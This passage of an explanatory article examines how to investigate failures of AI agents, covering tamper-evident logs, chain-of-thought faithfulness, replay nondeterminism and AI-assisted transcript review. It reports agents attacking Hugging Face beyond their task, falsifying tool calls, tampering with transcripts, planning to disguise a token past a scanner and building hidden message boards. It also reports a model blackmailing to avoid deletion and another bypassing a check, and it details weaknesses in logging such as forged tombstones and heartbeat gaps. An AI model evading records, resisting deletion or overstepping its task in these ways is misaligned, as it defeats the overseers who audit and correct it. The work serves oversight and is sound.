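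A company can run its own witness to check its log, but that won't reassure its customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, has an interest in making this point because he plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, but he is right. Haber and Stornetta had found the same weakness in their own scheme, where the only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. They made this difficult by having customers keep the certificates, so a challenger could ask the next customer in the sequence for theirs. A company can also publish its latest hash somewhere it can't later edit, such as a printed newspaper, as time-stamping services have done.

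### Finding one entry among a million

A simple chain is slow to check because someone who holds only the final hash needs everything after an early entry to confirm it. With a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, they need far less data.

The logging system first hashes each of the four entries above separately to get A, B, C and D. It then joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB, does the same with C and D to get CD, and hashes AB and CD together to get a single root. Proving that any one of the four entries belongs to the log takes two hashes. For the second entry, the system supplies the entry itself with A and CD. The checker hashes the entry to get B, hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes AB and CD together, and compares the result with the root that the witness holds.

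Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The same structure can show that a log has only grown. Suppose a witness holds the root of the first four entries and the log now has seven. The old root is one branch of the new tree, so the witness needs only one more hash, for the branch with the three new entries, to calculate the new root. If somebody had changed any of the first four entries, the result would not match the log's current root.

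Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed this method for logs kept by an untrusted party. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so speed is not a serious objection for most agents.

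Crosby and Wallach also insist that somebody has to ask for the proofs. If the log's keeper knows that nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry without being caught, so a company that buys a tamper-evident log and never audits it gains very little.

The best-known use of the method is Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. Work on it began in 2011, after attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates, and created fraudulent ones. Site owners can now watch the logs for certificates they never requested. But *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, acknowledges that a dishonest operator could show different people different versions of a log. Witnesses can detect this by comparing the roots they have received. Companies that run agents couldn't publish their logs,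 which contain other people's data, but they could publish the roots.

### A draft standard for agents' logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) applies hash chains to AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no formal standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless replaced. Sharif labels it as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for the first version listed it as an individual submission with no intended status.

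Each record has 12 required fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. The draft prescribes one way of writing the data before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash. Each record must also state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the recorder must write the record before any action that changes something outside the agent. In the deleted-table case, the log would contain the command even if the agent's next action crashed the recorder.

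The draft's treatment of contents is less convincing. It bans raw inputs and outputs from the records, which instead hold hashes of them, including hashes of a tool call's parameters and the agent's reasoning. This protects privacy, but the deleted-table log would show only that the agent ran purge.py, not that it added "--drop customers". An investigator would need the original text, which the draft lets companies keep in a separate system but doesn't require them to. Without it, the investigator could only hash guesses and look for a match. That might work for a short command, which a snoop could guess the same way, but it would be hopeless for a page of reasoning.

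Deletions create another weakness. When someone has a legal right to have their data erased, the draft replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the old record's hash, and checking software then accepts the break in the chain. But the next record also contains that hash, so anyone who can write to the log could blank out an embarrassing record, copy the hash into a tombstone and pass the check. The draft doesn't require the person who made the deletion to sign it. A witness should approve each tombstone, or companies could use Crosby and Wallach's method for proving that only entries allowed by an agreed rule were deleted.

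Sharif's draft lets an agent with little or no verified identity write its own records, and recommends a separate recorder with its own key for other agents. The recommendation is good, but the draft's general signing instructions still use the agent's key. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a rival draft, has the log's operator sign the entries so that an agent can't forge its own audit trail.

As an outside check, the draft also ends each session with a record containing the number of records and a hash of the whole session, which a separate append-only system should store. This comes too late for an agent that works for days, because a corrupted recorder could rewrite the entire session before closing it. Sharif's better proposal, at the back of the document, is to keep a second, append-only copy of the records under somebody else's control and compare the two copies every hour or day.

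These measures would take little computing time or storage. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds a record, and that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill at most 7.2 gigabytes a year, not counting the original text. The draft's legal claims need more care. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, and it applies the minimum log contents for biometric identification systems to all high-risk systems. Article 12 of the Act doesn't require tamper-evident logs.

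### What the hashes don't prove

A log can pass all of these checks and still mislead an investigator. One reason is that no hash can show that the recorder captured every action. If purge.py starts programs that the recorder doesn't detect, they are never recorded, so they leave no gap in the chain and the witness's count still matches the incomplete log.

A log may also record events that never happened. The chain seals whatever text it receives, so it would have protected July's falsified tool calls as firmly as genuine ones. Halo-record has the same limitation because it runs inside the agent's own software, and an agent that took over that software could feed it false entries.

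A valid chain also doesn't show that the recorder's entries are complete and accurate. A company could program it to leave out certain commands or write false entries from the start, and the witness would still store the hash. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, another Internet-Draft, argues that logs under an operator's control won't satisfy courts and insurers, and proposes that an independent party hold the evidence. This stops the operator from rewriting the evidence later. But an independent custodian can only keep what it receives, so somebody outside the company would also have to inspect the recorder.

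### Partial remedies and their costs

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to find some missing entries. If the recorder numbers each tool call and the log jumps from 5 to 7, entry 6 was lost or removed. The recorder has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbered its own actions could hide some by not counting them. Crashes will also cause gaps. Under the draft, companies are to insert a record explaining each gap, but an attacker could write one too, so staff have to check the gaps as well as the explanations.

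Numbering the entries doesn't reveal a gap if the recorder stops altogether, because there is no next entry. The recorder can also send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, with its latest count and hash. If the signal stops, the receiver raises an alarm or pauses the agent. The whole nine-second deletion could still fit between signals sent every ten seconds, and more frequent signals would cause more false alarms when the network was slow. A heartbeat also shows only that the recorder is running, so it would continue as usual while an agent worked through a route that the recorder couldn't monitor.

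A stricter rule would close more of the gap, at least for dangerous actions. Certificate Transparency aims to get browsers to refuse certificates that aren't in a public log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. A production database could likewise refuse to delete a table unless the request came with a signed receipt from the log. The agent could then hide a deletion only by breaking into the database or stealing the log's key. However, if the log failed, work that needed a receipt would stop. That's acceptable for deleting live data or moving money, but unreasonable for minor actions such as correcting spelling.

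Companies can also match an agent's log with the records of the services it used. Of these remedies, only this one can expose a false entry after the event. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes a common way to link the records of the user, the agent and the outside service. Matching is also the most expensive remedy, and it requires the company that runs the service to keep its logs for long enough, agree to share them and protect its customers' data.

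The four kinds of damage from the July attack therefore need different protection:

| Damage | Measures that help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | Immediate copies elsewhere, sequence numbers, heartbeats, receipts and a witness | The agent acts through a route that nobody records |
| False record | A recorder outside the agent's environment, and matching with other services' logs | The action leaves no trace anywhere else |
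| Altered past record | A hash chain or Merkle tree with an outside witness, which reveals the change, and append-only copies, which preserve the original | The agent changes an entry before the copy leaves or the witness receives the hash |
| Changed environment | Hashes of scripts, settings and test targets, taken before the run and stored elsewhere | The agent changes a file that nobody hashed |

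A company that mainly fears its own agents should spend first on a separate recorder and immediate copies. Hash chains and witnesses become essential when outsiders have to rely on the company's log, because the company can rewrite its own copies.

To guard against a changed environment, the permission filter in the deleted-table case could have approved purge.py by its hash instead of its name. It would then have blocked a version the agent had rewritten. Staff would have to reapprove the script after every legitimate edit and hash its settings file too.

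## Does a complete log explain why an agent failed?

An investigator with a complete, unaltered log can establish what the agent read, wrote and did. The reason it failed may still be unclear, because part of the cause may lie in the model's training, which took place before the log began.

Crash investigators can check flight data against physics. Altitude, speed and engine thrust have to be consistent with one another, so a false reading tends to stand out. The aircraft's documented design also helps investigators reconstruct information that no recorder stored, such as what the flight director showed the pilots of Air France 447.

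No document describes a language model in this way. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and its developer can't look up what it will do with a given input. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had all its own records but could offer only a hypothesis. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company thought that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together.

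### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt a method that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from one person's mistake back to the practices that made the mistake likely. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. System factors, which include the agent's training, system prompt and harness, are the same whenever anyone uses the agent. Contextual factors, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a misleading web page, are specific to the particular task. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good choice incorrectly.

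A cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors contribute to the error. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

In the invented case of the deleted customer table, an investigator with the full log could consider these explanations:

| Possible cause | Kind | Can the log settle it? |
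|---|---|---|
| The permission filter approved purge.py by name alone | System | Yes, together with the filter's code |
| Training had rewarded the agent for finishing quickly | System | No, because the log starts after training |
| The engineer's request was ambiguous | Contextual | Yes. The request names the test database, which rules this out |
| The team's instructions were wrong | Contextual | Yes. They contradict the script's settings file |
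| The agent never checked which server the script would contact | Cognitive (observation) | Yes. No tool call opens the settings file |
| The agent believed it was deleting test data | Cognitive (understanding) | Partly. Its reasoning states this, but written reasoning can be misleading |
| The agent would have dropped the table even if it had known the data was live | Cognitive (decision-making) | No. The log covers one run, in which the instructions pointed to test data |

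The log provides good evidence about the job and its surroundings, but poor evidence about training and the last two rows, which matter most for deciding how worried the company should be. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who study why models misbehave, calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew the action went against the user's intent and took it anyway. The command that deleted the table is consistent with either explanation.

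The post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, testers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the web search results that its model Claude Opus 4.5 received, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception, but closer examination showed that the model had treated the planted text as a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. The cases show that an investigator can't infer the motive from the action, but the researchers chose them to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

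### Is the chain of thought a cockpit voice recorder?

A cockpit voice recording and an agent's logged reasoning both preserve words from before anyone knew how the event would end. A pilot's remark can reveal what the crew had noticed, and an agent's reasoning can reveal a false assumption. But the cockpit recording captures sounds that occurred, while a chain of thought is an account the model generates, and it may leave out things that affected the model's next action.

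In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they omitted the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

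The researchers also trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the trick less than 2% of the time.

These percentages should not be applied to current agents. The models tested are well over a year old, and they could follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. An agent that plans a break-in over several days depends much more on its written reasoning to carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

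Raw reasoning was useful after the July attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Hugging Face's logs would have looked the same if the agents had believed that the company had agreed to the test. The investigators saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. The attack therefore counts as misalignment under the definitions in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*.

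The reasoning was also hard to interpret. Until their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, was a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. In their published report, they marked the parts of the paraphrased reasoning whose meaning they were unsure of.

They also could not explain why agents that went to such lengths to falsify their tool calls did not worry that a scorer might read their chains of thought. The agents may have got the idea that a scorer wouldn't from the research paper that described the evaluation. Or they may have learned it because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. The transcripts alone are not enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

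Keeping the chain of thought out of training also helps preserve its value as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide what they were doing. A company that trains a model this way may get transcripts that show fewer problems but learn less from them after an accident. Developers should therefore record, for each model version, whether they ever rewarded or penalised its reasoning.

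An investigator should give more weight to what an agent's reasoning contains than to what it omits, since a statement that the agent knows an action is forbidden is strong evidence and the lack of one proves little. In the deleted-table case, a mistake is the most likely explanation because the agent wrote "This is test data" 21 seconds after reading instructions that said the script always used the test database.

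Developers sometimes judge a chain of thought by its "monitorability", how well a monitor can use it to predict something specific, such as whether an agent is cheating. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigators need more than this, because they have to read the reasoning to find out which questions to ask. This is persuasive, since few people investigating Claude's made-up search results would have started by asking whether the model thought it was under attack.

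### Why a replay may take a different course

Investigators of an agent's failure can put the same model back in the same situation, which crash investigators can't do with a pilot. To do this, they need the exact model, the harness, every input and the original settings. According to Ezell and colleagues, these settings include the temperature and the random seed. A model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and software then picks one. The temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token, and the seed fixes the sequence of random choices.

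To recreate a failure, engineers also need the agent's environment as it was at the time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls file system snapshots a minimum and warns that outside services may have changed since. For the deleted table, engineers would need the old settings file, the old version of purge.py and a disposable copy of the database. The July attack would be much harder to recreate, since Hugging Face has repaired its systems and hundreds of agents were influencing one another. The post suggests that a language model could imitate a missing service, but the result would depend on how good the imitation was.

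Even identical inputs and settings may not reproduce a run. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the software always picked the most likely token. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

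The differences came from rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it groups the sums inside the model. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. A much smaller discrepancy can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

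He and colleagues changed the software so that the grouping no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The modified software was slower, taking 42 seconds in one test for work that normally took 26. A company that wanted to replay its agents exactly would have to be using the slower software before an incident, because the change can't recover the grouping used in an earlier run.

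A small change in wording can have larger effects for an agent than in a biography, where a different birthplace hardly matters, because the agent acts on what it writes. A single changed word can lead to a different command, and the result of that command affects everything the agent does next.

After the July attack, Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and withdrawn it from researchers. OpenAI had good reason to restrict a model that had just helped to attack another company, but the restriction also ruled out the most informative experiments. It would be better to let investigators run such a model under supervision on computers with no internet connection.

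### What repeated trials and retraining would add

Investigators can estimate how likely a bad decision was without reproducing the whole run. They can give the model the recorded inputs up to that point and have it generate the next step many times. If the agent chose to drop the table in 60 of 100 attempts, the company should expect the same failure often under those conditions. One in 100 would suggest a rarer fault. Even if the agent never dropped the table, the true rate could be almost 3%, because a failure that happens 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At a 3% rate, 10,000 similar jobs would lead to about 300 deleted tables.

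They can then change one detail at a time. If the agent no longer dropped the table once the instructions correctly named the production server, its false belief would largely explain the deletion. If it still dropped the table, the company would have a more serious problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals, cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

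The post also describes a test of whether a model called Kimi K2 Thinking was, in effect, lazy. The model was told to add an automatic check to some software and then save its work, but the check blocked the save because the software already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions to get around the check. Its reasoning often included complaints about how much work it would be to fix the errors.

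When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the model cheated less. When they described the situation as somebody else's, it never said that the errors should be left alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. They also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They cautioned that the model might have recognised the test, or been unwilling to hide its cheating for some other reason.

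Trials like these show what triggers a behaviour, but not how the model acquired it. METR therefore proposes, according to The Decoder, that incident investigators examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the underlying cause. In the July investigation, one researcher pointed out that the agents had in some cases been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this lead because training was outside the scope they had agreed.

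A training ablation could test that lead. OpenAI would train a version of the model without the cooperation exercises and see whether it still took orders from a message board. This would be much better evidence than the transcripts, but retraining a large model for every hypothesis would be extremely expensive, and a smaller model might behave differently. Removing one part of the training at a time could also miss a problem caused by two parts together, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o.

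Searching the training records for earlier cases takes fewer resources. OpenAI's search after the attack helped establish when the agents had communicated without authorisation, but not what had encouraged them to do so.

### Using AI to read the log

All of this assumes that somebody can find the important moments in the log. There were about 1,300 July transcripts, and many contained millions of tokens. At normal reading speed, a person would need about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, to read a transcript of 5 million tokens.

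Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. By the last visit, they could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check thoroughly in the time they had.

Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The answers also depended heavily on how the investigators phrased the question. Using a narrow definition, they estimated that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates used looser definitions, which also covered some tampering with the scorer, and were around 50%.

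More worryingly, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding title, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board, although those agents were also attackers and their approval did not excuse it.

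Favouritism is another risk, because Sol had also powered some of the attacking agents. The guide by Dubois and colleagues warns that models used to assess transcripts sometimes rate their own output or that of similar models more highly. They can also overlook material in the middle of a long text, report things that aren't there, or start doing the task in the transcript instead of assessing it.

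The guide recommends making the model cite the passage that supports each finding and comparing its judgements with people's. It also advises checking a sample of the transcripts in which the model found nothing. Investigators could easily neglect this check because they tend to concentrate on what the model has flagged.

An AI-assisted search can miss a whole group of transcripts. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by the company's own models. Anthropic later disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

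Investigators should use at least one model from a different developer, and plant known falsifications in the transcripts to measure how many it finds. To avoid sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, they could run a downloadable model on the company's computers, as Hugging Face did in July. Wijk and colleagues believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but they had only six days on site.

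### Can a company fix what it can't fully explain?

Engineers often repair a fault before they understand all its causes. After the customer table disappeared, the company could correct the settings file, the instructions, the filter and the account's permissions without any theory of how the model works.

But some repairs depend on the agent's motive more than others. Correct instructions help only if the agent made a mistake and would have followed them. Removing its access to production protects the table whether the agent was careless or knew what it was doing, as long as it can't regain access. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a similar distinction. A simple filter that requires a person's approval before any destructive command may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately evading control will look for a way around it.

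In July, when an automated scanner rejected a file because it contained a database token, one agent planned how to disguise the token.

A company should therefore start with repairs that work whatever the agent's motive, such as limiting access. It needs to investigate motives and training, which takes longer, before deciding whether to give the same model, or one trained similarly, more access. When OpenAI replaced its package server on 6 July, it erased the agents' message board but did not change whatever had led them to build it. By 8 July, a new group of agents had set up two more.
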